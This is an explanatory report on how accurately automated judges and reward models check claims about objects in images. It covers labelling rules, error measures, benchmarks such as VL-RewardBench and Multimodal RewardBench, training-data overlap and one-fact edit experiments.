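# How reliably reward models and automated judges check facts about objects in images

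## What evaluators check and how their errors are counted

Developers use evaluators, which are automated systems that score other AI systems' answers about images or the images they make from written prompts. To score these accurately, an evaluator has to get plain facts right. For example, a photograph shows a woman standing behind a table in a kitchen, facing the camera. A dog sits beside her in the left half of the picture, and a red bowl lies in the lower right corner. Three chairs are in full view, and a sliver of a fourth shows above the far edge of the table. An AI system is asked to describe the scene and answers: "There is a dog in the kitchen. There are three chairs. The bowl is in the lower right corner. The dog is to the left of the woman."

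That answer makes four object-level claims, meaning statements about the existence, number, location or spatial relation of objects in an image. If the answer had also mentioned a cat, the cat would be a hallucination, which is content that the image does not show. Marking the four claims is harder than it looks, because the claims about the chairs and the dog's position are neither true nor false until somebody sets a rule for judging them.

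### What makes a claim true

An existence claim is true if the picture contains at least one object of the named kind, so its truth depends on what counts as an object of that kind. Hays's lecture slides *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* reproduce the 2011 labelling rules of PASCAL VOC, a widely used collection of labelled photographs. Annotators had to label armchairs and deckchairs as chairs, but not stools or benches. They labelled objects in mirrors, and objects in posters only if photorealistic. They skipped an object when less than 10–20% of it was visible and they could not be sure of its class. For example, a lone tyre might belong to a car or a truck, but a foot can only belong to a person. Under these rules, "there is a dog" is true if the only dog in the picture is reflected in a mirror, but false if the only dog is a cartoon on a calendar.

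A count claim needs the same border plus a rule for partly hidden objects, and published rules conflict. *CAPTURe* (2025), a counting test, instructs models to count any object with some part visible in the frame. The kitchen has four chairs under that rule, so the claim is false. Under the PASCAL VOC rule, an annotator could skip the sliver, which leaves three chairs and makes the claim true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a third rule for computer-generated images in *Verifier Choice is a Benchmark Design Variable*. Their annotators marked an image as ambiguous when blur, occlusion, cropping or merged parts made the count unreliable, and an ambiguous image could not pass. An evaluator can therefore be marked wrong on the kitchen for following a sensible rule that differs from the benchmark's.

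Location claims give one object's position within the picture, either in words such as "in the lower right corner" or as box coordinates. Words like "corner" are imprecise, so datasets tend to use boxes, but boxes also need a convention for how much of the object to include. PASCAL VOC's box covers only the visible part of an object, not its estimated full extent, so the box for the fourth chair would be a thin strip.

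Relation claims describe where one object is relative to another, so they depend on a frame of reference, the viewpoint that defines "left" or "behind". From the camera, the dog is to the left of the woman, but she faces the camera, so from her own viewpoint the dog is on her right. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a ball that is behind a car from the camera's viewpoint, to the car's left from the viewpoint of a woman standing nearby, and to its right from the car's own. English speakers prefer the camera's view when no frame is specified, but speakers of other languages may not. Each direction also covers a region. Lee and colleagues accept any position within the half-circle centred on the named direction, so a ball at the front left of another ball counts as both "in front" and "to the left". Chen, Wei and Liao (2026), in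 *AlloEgo-VLM*, point out that everyday descriptions frequently omit the frame, and they found that existing models often give inconsistent answers. Some apparent errors on relation claims are disagreements about the frame, and they can't be told apart from real errors unless the benchmark states its frame.

### From pixels to words

Most evaluators contain a vision-language model (VLM), which takes an image and text and produces text. A vision encoder divides the image into small squares, called patches, and turns each into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises what the patch contains. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes the remaining steps in a typical VLM, from an open model family by Alibaba. A small network merges each two-by-two block of embeddings into one visual token, and a language model then processes these tokens together with the words of the question. *VTCBench*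 (2025) reports that Qwen3-VL's patches are 16 pixels wide, so an image of 896 × 896 pixels yields 56 × 56 patches and, after merging, 784 tokens. Each token represents a square 32 pixels wide.

The language model produces its answer one piece of text at a time, each time computing which piece is likely to come next given the visual tokens and the text so far. It can do this without listing or counting the objects. It outputs "three chairs" because those words scored as likely, and that likelihood depends partly on what its training makes probable regardless of the image.

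How a model resizes an image affects how much detail it can check. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) explains that some models, including InternVL3 and Gemma-3, resize every image to one fixed size and so always produce the same number of tokens. Any extra resolution in the original is lost. Other models use more tokens for larger images, up to a limit. OpenAI's developer documentation gives the limits for GPT-6 Astra. At the "high" detail setting, the service divides an image into patches 32 pixels wide and allows at most 2,500 of them, so it reduces a 2048 × 2048 image to 1600 × 1600. A mug 40 pixels wide in the original shrinks to about 31 pixels, less than the width of a patch. The "original" setting would have kept it at full size. Two laboratories that use the same model as an evaluator can therefore give it different versions of an image without noticing, if their detail settings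 differ. OpenAI also lists approximate counts and imprecise spatial localisation among the known limitations of its vision models, and evaluators do miss basic visual facts of this sort on benchmarks.

### Kinds of evaluator

The simplest evaluator to set up is a judge, a VLM prompted to score or compare outputs. To score one answer, the judge gets the image, the question and the answer, and returns a mark or a verdict. To compare two, it gets an answer pair, which is two answers to the same question, and must pick the one that people labelled as better. Models tend to favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, so *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) gave the judge each pair five times, with the answers in random order, and took the majority vote.

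A reward model is a model that developers have trained to give scores, which they then use to select outputs or to train another model. The standard type takes a VLM and adds a small "head" that converts its final internal state into a single number $r$. Training data consist of answer pairs, and for each pair the training procedure reduces the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}}),$$

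where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A lead of 2 points for the better answer gives $\sigma = 0.88$ and a small loss; a lead for the worse answer gives a large one. Only the difference enters the formula. One could add 100 to every score and the loss would not change, so a scalar score has no built-in pass mark, and a developer who wants to reject false answers has to find a threshold separately.

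*BaseReward* (2025) distinguishes models that output only a number, models that write a critique before scoring, and generative reward models, which write their verdict as text, much as a judge does. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a scalar model that takes all the candidate answers in one sequence and scores them together, which lets later answers draw on earlier ones and avoids processing the same image repeatedly. A process reward model scores each step of a written solution instead of only the final answer. If a solution to a seating puzzle miscounts the kitchen chairs in its first step and then reasons correctly, a process reward model should mark down that step, whereas a score on the final answer would not show where the error occurred.

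Two further kinds of evaluator come mostly from work on generated images. A question-answering scorer turns the prompt into questions ("Is there a dog?", "Are there three chairs?"), has a VLM answer them from the image, and counts the answers that match the prompt. TIFA (2023) works this way. VQAScore (2024) instead asks a model a single question, whether the image shows what the whole prompt describes, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. A detector-based scorer uses a detector, a vision model that returns boxes or masks around the objects named to it. *GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) used one to check presence, number, position and colour. After detection, ordinary code counts the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold or compares the positions of two boxes. This makes the verdict easy to inspect, but a missed box produces a wrong count that nothing later corrects,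 and the code must use one fixed frame of reference when it compares positions.

*MSRL* (2026) divides the tasks these tools serve into visual understanding and visual generation. In visual understanding, the evaluator checks an answer's claims against a given image, and a mismatch means the answer is wrong. In visual generation, the claims come from the prompt, and a mismatch means the image is wrong. The same VLM can do both tasks, but results from one only partly carry over to the other. Generated images can contain things that photographs rarely do, such as two chairs that share a leg, and it may be unclear whether such objects can be counted at all. Li, Wang and colleagues had this problem with traffic lights. A generated pole with several signal heads broke their counting rule, and annotators rejected the image even when every light was easy to see. An evaluator can also test the same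 fact in different ways, either by reporting a number without knowing what the prompt requested or by answering "are there exactly three?"

### Measures of error

Two rates measure the errors of an evaluator that passes or fails single claims. The false-acceptance rate is the share of false claims it passes, and the false-rejection rate is the share of true claims it fails. If an evaluator ignores the image and passes claims at random, the two rates add up to 100%, no matter how often it passes them.

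An error rate depends on which images are counted in its denominator. In *EPIC* (2026), a paper on steering image generators, GPT-5.5 re-examined 227 images that the original GenEval scorer had failed and judged that 190 of them (84%) satisfied the prompt. That 84% is the share of rejections that look mistaken. The false-rejection rate is the share of good images that GenEval failed, so calculating it would also require the number of good images that GenEval passed. Re-examining failed images also gives no information about how often GenEval passes bad ones. GPT-5.5 is itself an evaluator that can make mistakes, so the 190 are only suspected errors.

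Researchers usually compress the two rates into one number. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is the obvious choice and a poor one when most claims are true. Balanced accuracy averages the share of true claims passed and the share of false claims failed. Macro-F1 computes an F1 score for each class and averages the two; for false claims, F1 is twice the number correctly failed, divided by that same doubled number plus all the mistakes of either kind. Cohen's kappa starts from observed agreement with the reference labels, $p_o$, and discounts the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce given how often each side says yes:

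$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

The table uses invented figures to show how these measures behave on two sets of 1,000 claims. One evaluator rejects 5% of true claims and accepts 30% of false ones, and the other is a dummy that accepts everything.

| Measure | Evaluator, 40 false claims | Evaluator, 500 false claims | Dummy, 40 false claims | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94% | 82.5% | 96% | Depends on the mix of claims |
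| Balanced accuracy | 82.5% | 82.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.49 | Not fixed: a coin gets 0.37 with 40 false claims, 0.50 with 500 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The dummy scores higher on plain accuracy. Macro-F1 and kappa reveal its poor performance, but both also change a lot when only the mix of claims changes, so their values can't be compared across benchmarks with different mixes. For these reasons, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Balanced Accuracy* that balanced accuracy should decide which judge to use. In one of their cases, 8.3% of 1,000 items were positive. A judge that caught 76% of the positives had higher balanced accuracy than one that caught 57% (0.81 to 0.75), but lower accuracy, F1 and macro-F1. They also show that the evaluator's two rates determine what fraction of a real difference between two models appears in the results.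 That fraction is the share of true claims passed plus the share of false claims failed, minus 1. For the invented evaluator it is 0.65, so a true gap of 10 percentage points would show up as 6.5.

Kappa is still useful when the reference labels are themselves in doubt. In the counting audit by Li, Wang and colleagues, two annotators agreed on whether an image was countable for 94.29% of 280 images, yet kappa was only 0.636. Most images were countable, so chance alone would have produced about 84% agreement, according to the formula. For VL-RewardBench, kappa between pairs of annotators ranged from 0.56 to 0.90, with a mean of 0.70. It makes no sense to credit evaluators with more precision than the labels have.

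The usual measure for answer pairs is pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the answer that people labelled better. Random guessing would score 50% on pairs and 25% when the evaluator must pick the best of four answers. An overall average can hide poor performance in one category. VL-RewardBench therefore also reports a macro average, which gives each category equal weight, because 749 of its 1,250 pairs concern hallucination and only 183 concern general instructions.

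### Five claims in one answer

Real answers contain several claims, and errors on individual claims add up. Suppose the kitchen answer also mentions a clock on the wall, making five claims. The evaluator checks each claim independently with the rates above and passes the answer only if every claim passes. A fully true answer passes with probability 0.95⁵, or 0.77. An answer with one false claim passes with probability 0.95⁴ × 0.30, or 0.24. If 200 of 1,000 answers contain one false claim and the rest are fully true, about 619 true answers and 49 false ones pass, so about 7% of the passed answers are wrong.

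| False-acceptance rate | Chance that an answer with one false claim passes | Share of passed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.12 | 4% |
| 30% | 0.24 | 7% |
| 60% | 0.49 | 14% |
| 100% | 0.81 | 21% |

Doubling false acceptance nearly doubles the share of passing answers that are wrong. The evaluator in the bottom row never catches a false claim but still rejects some true answers, so its wrong share is higher than the 20% among unfiltered answers. Doubling false rejection from 5% to 10% barely changes the wrong share, which rises from 7.3% to 7.7%, but it lowers the chance that a fully true answer passes from 0.77 to 0.59. Longer answers also pass less often, and with twenty claims only 36% of fully true answers would pass even at 5% false rejection.

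This is a reason to want both rates and not just balanced accuracy. If the rates were swapped, so that the evaluator rejected 30% of true claims and accepted 5% of false ones, balanced accuracy would still be 82.5%, but only 17% of fully true answers would pass, and about 2% of the passed answers would be wrong. Pairwise accuracy leaves out even more. Given one fully true answer and one with a false claim, the original evaluator would choose correctly about 76% of the time, if it chose at random whenever both passed or both failed. An evaluator that passed every true answer and 47% of the false ones would also score 76%, as would one that passed 53% of the true answers and no false ones.

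The calculation's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent. Li, Wang and colleagues had Qwen3.5-27B, a 2026 model, answer about five yes/no questions per image ("exactly two?", "exactly three?" and so on). It answered 97.11% of the questions correctly, but accepted the correct count and no other for only 90.44% of the images. If errors at that rate were independent, it would have got roughly 86% of the images right, so the errors were clustered. They clustered by object, with the model getting every chair image right but only 63.33% of the images of dresser drawers. An average error rate per claim will therefore be too high for some subjects and much too low for others.

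Clustering matters most when people use an evaluator to choose between answers. In Best-of-N selection, a system samples N answers to the same question and keeps the one the evaluator scores highest. With the invented pass/fail evaluator and a random pick among the answers that pass, four samples reduce the share of wrong answers from 20% to about 8%. More samples help very little, because 7% of the answers that pass are wrong, and the share can't fall below that. Even the 7% floor assumes that the evaluator's errors are independent across samples. If it accepts "three chairs" for this kitchen every time, and the correct count under the rule in force is four, sampling more answers won't remove the error, and people may then use the same scores to train the next model.

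## Benchmarks with labelled answers

An evaluator that makes a mistake once, such as accepting the wrong number of chairs, will probably repeat it, so developers want to know in advance which facts it gets wrong. They usually test it on a benchmark, a fixed set of images with answers that people have already checked.

The early benchmarks for object-level claims took their labels from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined objects from 80 common categories. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues used these labels to build CHAIR, a measure of hallucination in captions. A program finds the words in a caption that name COCO categories and checks each against the photograph's annotations. One version of the score is the share of mentioned objects that are absent, and the other is the share of captions that mention at least one absent object. If a caption of the kitchen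 lists a dog, chairs, a bowl and a cat, one of its four objects is absent, so it scores 25% on the first version and counts as a failure on the second. The program does not check how many chairs the caption claims or where it places the dog. Mentioning fewer objects can also improve a caption's score. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) caution that a better CHAIR score shows fewer mentions of absent COCO objects, not that captions are more factual in general or equally informative.

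POPE (2023) replaced captions with yes/no questions such as "Is there a cat in the image?" Half the questions name an object that is present and half name one that is absent. The absent objects come from three lists: random objects, objects that are common across the whole collection, and objects that often appear with the ones in the picture, such as a fork for a photo of a kitchen. Questions from the third list are the hardest, because a model can answer "yes" based on what its training leads it to expect, whatever the image shows.

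CHAIR and POPE check only whether objects are present in an image, and they test the models that write answers. In 2024, researchers started building benchmarks to test whether a judge can find the false claim in a long answer it did not write.

### How VL-RewardBench chose its pairs

VL-RewardBench has 1,250 answer pairs, 318 of which test reasoning. The others, on hallucination and general instructions, come from five existing datasets with preference labels. Most such pairs are easy for strong models, so Li, Wei and colleagues selected difficult ones. They had four small vision-language models, each with about 7 billion parameters, judge every pair three times with the answers in random order. They kept the 3,785 pairs that all four models got wrong at least twice.

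A filter like this also collects bad labels. Suppose a pool has 10,000 pairs and 2% of its labels are wrong. On 60% of the pairs all four models choose the truly better answer, and on 10% they all choose the truly worse one. The filter keeps 980 correctly labelled pairs that the models got wrong, plus 120 mislabelled pairs that they got right. Wrong labels now make up 11% of the set instead of 2%. (These figures are invented, but the effect occurs whenever the filter models are right more often than they are wrong.)

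So the human check that followed was essential. Three of the authors went through the pairs, spending about 65 seconds on each, and two more reviewed those that remained. They removed pairs with a wrong label, two incorrect answers, only stylistic differences, poor images, or questions that needed specialist knowledge. This left 932 of the 3,785 pairs. On 100 pairs, the mean kappa between annotators was 0.70, which corresponds to about 85% raw agreement if both verdicts were equally common. The final labels should be more reliable than this suggests, because the annotators settled disagreements by discussion.

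The annotators also tagged 895 of these pairs by the kind of error in the worse answer. The margins of error below are for an error rate near 50% in each group.

| Error tag | Pairs | 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | 531 | ±4 |
| Recognition (text, position, scene, faces) | 184 | ±7 |
| Visual attribute | 69 | ±12 |
| Counting | 60 | ±13 |
| Other | 51 | ±14 |

Claims about location and relations have no separate tag. Mistakes about position get the same recognition tag as misread signs and misidentified faces, so a recognition score can't show whether an evaluator confuses left and right.

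For the reasoning pairs, Li, Wei and colleagues collected answers to exam questions and visual mathematics problems from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They paired answers whose lengths differed by less than 10% and used no small-model filter. GPT-4o drafted the preference labels and people verified them, which reduced 1,204 candidate pairs to 318.

### Scores, error rates and repeated votes

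The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had a macro average of 62.4%, almost the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro's 62.5%. (The paper's abstract reports 65.4% for GPT-4o, which matches neither this macro average nor the 65.8% overall accuracy in the results table.) The best open model, Llama-3.2-90B, got 53.9%. Qwen2-VL-72B got 43.0%, which is worse than guessing.

Errors were most frequent on plain visual facts. GPT-4o-mini misjudged 67.9% of the existence pairs, and Qwen2-VL-7B misjudged 80.9% of the recognition pairs. The average error rate on reasoning pairs was 41.8%. Larger models did better at counting. Qwen2-VL's error rate fell from 74.1% at 7 billion parameters to 55.9% at 72 billion. But there were only 60 counting pairs, so the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at 62% to 83% for the small model and 43% to 68% for the large one. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the 95% interval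 for the 18-point improvement runs from about 1 to 35 points. Comparing the models pair by pair might narrow that range, but 60 pairs are too few to rank evaluators on counting unless their error rates are very far apart.

Repeated voting helped only the strongest judge. Going from one vote to seven raised GPT-4o's macro average from 60.3% to 62.7%, while GPT-4o-mini stayed about level. Going from one vote to five lowered Qwen2-VL-72B's average by 1.7 points and Molmo-72B's by 2.6 points. Voting can help or hurt because it strengthens whatever the judge already tends to choose. If each vote is independently right 60% of the time, a majority of seven is right 71% of the time, but if each vote is right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 29% of the time. GPT-4o's gain of 2.4 points is much smaller than the 11 points that independent votes would give, so most of its errors must recur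 on the same pairs.

### Is perception the bottleneck?

Li, Wei and colleagues conclude that visual perception, rather than reasoning, is the main weakness of these judges. The error rates above seem to support this, but the two groups of pairs aren't comparable. The perception pairs were chosen because four models got them wrong, and the reasoning pairs weren't chosen this way.

Qwen2-VL-7B scored 19.1% on the hallucination pairs, so reversing each of its verdicts would have given 80.9%, more than any of the 16 models achieved. A judge whose only problem was perceiving images poorly would score near 50%. Qwen2-VL-7B scored far lower because it was one of the four models used to filter the pairs, and the filter removed those that Qwen2-VL-7B had judged correctly. If the same filter had selected the reasoning pairs, the model's reasoning score would have fallen sharply too.

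The filter doesn't fully explain the low scores, since GPT-4o-mini scored 34.5% on hallucination pairs and Pixtral-12B scored 25.9%, and neither was used in the filtering. Something about the wrong answers in these pairs leads judges from several developers to prefer them. That supports the paper's hypothesis that the small models' failures are widespread, but it doesn't show how common such pairs are in ordinary use. They may be rare, since Gemini models scored above 95% when Li, Wei and colleagues drew pairs at random with the same mix of tasks.

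Even on the filtered pairs, the ordering doesn't hold for every model. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher on hallucination (72.5%) than on reasoning (64.2%), a gap too large to be due to chance. A later scorer that Li, Fan and colleagues built on Qwen3-VL-32B also scored higher on hallucination (81.0%) than on reasoning (66.3%).

A benchmark that had no such filter provides better evidence for the perception claim. Yang and colleagues collected 240 questions from users of a VLM website, had eight models answer them and had people rank the answers. An evaluator sees four of the answers and must pick the best.

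| Evaluator | Visual questions (80) | Visual reasoning (80) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.3% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5% | 58.8% |

Of the 18 evaluators in this comparison, 16 did better on reasoning questions than on visual ones. With 80 questions per category, most of the individual gaps are uncertain, but their consistency suggests a real difference. The comparison is still flawed, because the four answers to a visual question may have been closer in quality than the four answers to a reasoning question. A fair test has to put both visual and reasoning errors into answers to the same question, as some of the one-fact experiments do.

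### Multimodal RewardBench and its successor

Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) came to nearly the opposite conclusion about where judges are weak. In *Multimodal RewardBench*, which has 5,211 answer pairs in six areas, they reported that most models struggled with reasoning and safety. For the knowledge and mathematics questions, they sampled ten answers from one model and dropped the question if all ten were right or all ten were wrong, so these pairs are of medium difficulty for the models that wrote them. They didn't select pairs in any area on the basis that small models get them wrong.

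Three annotators judged each long answer. In early trials, all three agreed on whether an answer was correct only 61% of the time, partly because some annotators objected to details that the image didn't make clear, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. This rose to 75% after annotators were told to focus on major errors and omissions. For short visual questions, the benchmark reuses answers from three existing datasets and pairs each correct answer with a wrong option or a wrong number.

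| Category | Pairs | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short visual questions | 1,200 | 85.6% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Correctness of long answers | 623 | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.6% |
| Knowledge | 630 | 73.9% | 66.3% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | 514 | 68.6% | 68.9% | 67.6% |
| Coding | 582 | 65.1% | 55.5% | 62.1% |
| Safety: bias | 508 | 76.8% | 94.5% | 74.8% |
| Safety: toxicity | 500 | 60.6% | 58.2% | 58.8% |

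The paper emphasizes reasoning and safety and passes over the second row, where all three judges did worse on the correctness of long answers than on mathematics. Most of the long answers are detailed captions, and many of their claims concern objects. The same judges scored about 87% on short visual questions, some of which ask for object counts. Plausibly, these judges can often verify a fact when it is the whole answer but fail to when it is one claim among twenty. However, the categories also differ in their images and labels, and the long answers contain reasoning errors and omissions as well as visual mistakes, so length can't explain the whole gap of roughly 24 points.

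The instruction to focus on major errors makes the labels less useful for measuring how well judges check claims about objects. If one caption of a kitchen miscounts the chairs and the other is vague about the whole scene, an annotator may reasonably mark the first as better. A judge that prefers the second because of the miscount is then marked wrong, even though it caught a real error.

Hu and colleagues released Multimodal RewardBench 2 in 2025, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing text and images together, and reasoning. Li, Fan and colleagues report that, as judges, GPT-4o averages 59.7% across the four tasks and Qwen3-VL-32B averages 64.6%. Three of the tasks involve generated images, and the average mixes facts about objects with matters such as visual quality, so it is weak evidence of whether a judge can count objects.

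### Scores from 2026

In April 2026, Yang and colleagues tested newer judges on both older benchmarks. The GPT-4o row gives the original papers' figures for comparison.

| Evaluator | VL-RewardBench, macro average | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 62.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-5 | 75.0% | 64.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | 82.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.6% | 78.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 67.1% | 79.0% |
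| Yang and colleagues' reward model | 82.2% | 73.2% |

These judges date from 2025, and newer models may well score higher. The released files are slightly smaller than the published benchmarks. *DT2IT-MRM* (2026), a paper on training reward models, lists 1,247 pairs for VL-RewardBench and 4,711 for Multimodal RewardBench. The public version of Multimodal RewardBench leaves out the toxicity pairs for licensing reasons. GPT-4o's score becomes 72.8% on those 4,711 pairs.

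The best judge differs between the two benchmarks. GPT-5 leads the general-purpose models on VL-RewardBench but trails Gemini 2.5 Pro by almost 18 points on the other benchmark. A developer who chose a judge from a single leaderboard could easily pick the wrong one for checking images.

The highest score on VL-RewardBench needs particular caution because the model's training data may overlap with the test pairs. Yang and colleagues trained the model partly on RLAIF-V, VLFeedback, POVID and WildVision, which are four of the five datasets that supplied VL-RewardBench's hallucination and general pairs. Li, Fan and colleagues found that 326 of the benchmark's 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V alone. Reward models that they trained on RLAIF-V scored 80% on the overlapping pairs, compared with 60–64% for models that had never seen the data, but had no lead on the remaining 921 pairs. The scores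 of Yang and colleagues' model are consistent with the same problem. When they trained it on a subset of 73,000 samples, it scored 62.1% on VL-RewardBench and 73.8% on Multimodal RewardBench. With all 436,000 samples, its VL-RewardBench score rose by 20 points, while its Multimodal RewardBench score didn't rise. The extra data could have made the model better at spotting hallucinations, but a score on the 921 pairs that don't overlap with RLAIF-V would be much stronger evidence of this than the score on the full benchmark.

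Overall scores can also hide differences in what evaluators have learned. Li, Fan and colleagues trained small scorers, called probes, on the internal states of a Qwen3-VL model without changing the model itself. Two probes trained on different portions of the same edited captions effectively tied on five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, scoring 59.7% and 60.3%. On VL-RewardBench, the second probe did better on hallucination pairs (78.4% to 72.0%), while the first did better on reasoning pairs (63.4% to 56.8%). The hallucination scores give good reason to prefer the second probe for checking claims about objects, but the Multimodal RewardBench scores don't show this advantage.

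Scores in the bias category of Multimodal RewardBench had almost nothing to do with bias. The preferred answer in these pairs is "unclear", in response to questions such as whether a pictured person is rich or poor. A probe on the 2-billion-parameter model scored 99.8% in this category, and one on the 8-billion-parameter model scored 18.7%. Li, Fan and colleagues traced the difference to answer length, which had opposite effects on the two probes' scores. The probe on the larger model was ahead by more than 5 points on the five categories they used for comparison, but the bias category alone put it behind overall.

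### Labels on single steps

Answer pairs show which answer an evaluator prefers, but not whether it detected the error. VisualProcessBench, which Wang and colleagues released in 2025, tests this more directly. Human annotators marked the steps of model-written solutions to visual problems as correct or incorrect, and an evaluator has to do the same. The benchmark is therefore well suited to testing both process reward models and judges without special training.

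Gemini 2.5 Pro, used as a plain judge, scores a macro-F1 of 67.1. This is clearly better than a coin flip, which would get at most 50, but evaluators that behave very differently can get similar scores. If one step in five is wrong, an evaluator that catches 45% of the wrong steps and rejects 12% of the correct ones gets a macro-F1 of about 67, and so does one that catches 70% and rejects 25%. The combined score also doesn't separate errors in reading the diagram from algebra mistakes.

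Other step-level benchmarks use less human labour and provide more detailed labels. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes two of them. SVIP turns a solution into an executable visual program and automatically labels each step for relevance, logic and the correctness of attributes. VLRMBench combines AI annotation with human verification and covers steps, final outcomes and critiques. Separate labels for attributes and logic help distinguish visual errors from reasoning errors, provided the automatic labels are correct.

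### Errors in the labels

Every score so far measures agreement with the reference labels, so an evaluator that judges an image correctly loses a point when the label is wrong. If 5% of labels are wrong, a perfect evaluator scores 95%, and one that makes the same mistakes as the annotators can score higher.

POPE inherited label errors from COCO. If annotators overlooked a cup on a crowded shelf, POPE may count "yes" as a hallucination when a model is asked whether the image contains a cup. If they labelled a stool as a chair, POPE counts "yes" as correct when asked about a chair, though the right answer is "no". Neuhaus and Hein (2025) re-annotated the images for *RePOPE* and found that the label errors were unevenly spread across POPE's subsets. Correcting them noticeably changed the ranking of models, including which one appeared to hallucinate least, even though existence is the simplest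 object-level claim to check.

Labels for relation questions seem more prone to error. An audit in VLM-UQBench, a benchmark of uncertainty in VLMs, flagged 138 of 600 items (23%), of which 94 were relation questions and none were counting questions. These counts aren't error rates, which would depend on how many questions of each type the 600 items included. But one would expect relation questions to dominate if annotators and question writers used different frames of reference, or disagreed about where "beside" ends and "in front of" begins. An evaluator's low score on spatial relations may therefore partly reflect errors in the answer key, so anyone reporting such a score should first have people recheck a sample of the items the evaluator failed.

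## Experiments that change one fact at a time

A low score on spatial relations could come from a faulty answer key, from answer pairs that differ in length or style, or from an evaluator that misreads positions. A one-fact edit separates these causes, which a benchmark average mixes together, by changing a single fact in the text or the image and nothing else. For example, a researcher changes "The dog is to the left of the woman" to "The dog is to the right of the woman" in the kitchen answer and has the evaluator score both versions. The image and the question stay the same, so a consistent difference between the scores must come from the changed word.

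When two captions differ in more than one fact, an evaluator can learn the wrong differences. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a small scorer to prefer captions written by people over captions that a VLM wrote for the same images. These pairs differed in author, length and style as well as in facts, and the scorer got only 36% on Multimodal RewardBench, which is below chance. Another scorer learned to prefer an image's own caption to the caption of a different image. It reached 99% accuracy in training but did worse on the benchmark than the untrained model. Learning to pick the caption on the right topic evidently didn't help it check the details. Changing "a red fence" to "a blue fence" within one caption removes most of these shortcuts.

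An evaluator that ignores the image can sometimes pass a test that edits only the text. "The cup is under the table" is a less likely sentence than "The cup is on the table", so the evaluator could score the false version lower based on the wording alone. Editing the image and keeping the sentence fixed prevents this, because an evaluator that ignores the image must then give the same score both times. But it is harder to change only one fact in an image. Moving a chair also changes its shadow and exposes whatever was behind it.

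### One hundred questions with two errors each

In *RelPRM*, Gui, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested visual and reasoning errors in solutions to the same questions, which VL-RewardBench does not do. They took 100 questions and images from VisualProcessBench and wrote two solution steps for each, one that describes a relation in the image and a later one that does a calculation. They then made a wrong version of each step. In the relation step they changed one phrase and no numbers, and in the calculation step they changed only the result.

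VisualPRM-8B, a process reward model with 8 billion parameters from the developers of VisualProcessBench, scored the resulting 400 steps. For each step, it received the image, the question and the preceding steps, but nothing that came later. A pair counted as a success only if the correct version scored higher, so ties were failures.

One question shows a triangle in which the leg labelled y is adjacent to a marked 60° angle. The correct calculation is 20 cos(60°) = 10.

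| Step | Score of correct version | Edit | Score of edited version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | 0.818 | Result changed from 10 to 11 | 0.037 |
| Relation | 0.924 | Leg y called "opposite" the angle | 0.963 |

The wrong sum reduced the score almost to zero, but the wrong relation raised it slightly. The relation error matters just as much to the solution, since a solver who believed y was opposite the angle would use the sine and get about 17.3.

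Over all 100 questions, VisualPRM-8B ranked the correct version higher in 95 calculation pairs (95% interval about 89% to 98%) but only 64 relation pairs (about 54% to 73%). Both results come from the same questions, so they are best compared using the interval for the 31-point gap. That interval depends on how many questions the model failed in both pairs, but even in the least favourable case it runs from about 20 to 42 points, so the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

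The relation result may also overstate how well the model would reject false claims, since a false step can score lower than the true one and still pass. Gui and colleagues use a pass mark of 0.8 when they run VisualProcessBench, and both the true and false versions of the triangle relation pass.

They suggest that the training labels are the cause. VisualPRM's developers labelled each step by sampling continuations of the solution from that point and checking how often they reached the right answer. If a step says that an arrow points from B to A when it points from A to B, the continuations may still reach the right answer, so the false step gets a good label. Recovering from a wrong sum is probably harder. This explanation is plausible, but the diagnostic doesn't test it, because it includes no model trained on the same steps with different labels.

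Part of the gap also has a simpler explanation. An evaluator can tell that 20 cos(60°) isn't 11 without looking at the triangle, so the comparison is between a claim that the text alone can refute and one that can be checked only against the image. This supports the view that evaluators are weaker on visual facts, but it doesn't show where the visual check fails. The model might fail to find the marked angle, or find it and fail to connect "adjacent" with the correct side.

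The experiment tested one baseline model from 2025. The authors wrote the steps and the edits themselves, and they used the test to demonstrate their own model. VisualProcessBench also consists mostly of mathematical diagrams, so 64% isn't an estimate of how often an evaluator would catch a false statement about where a dog is in a photograph.

### Scenes generated by a program

The same paper introduces RelProcessBench, which tests relations on a much larger scale. A program picks a task, such as deciding whether object E is to the left of object R. It generates a scene as a list of objects with positions, attributes and connections, and draws the image from that list. It also runs the task on the list to check whether each step of a solution is true. Because the program placed every object, the labels don't depend on an annotator noticing them all.

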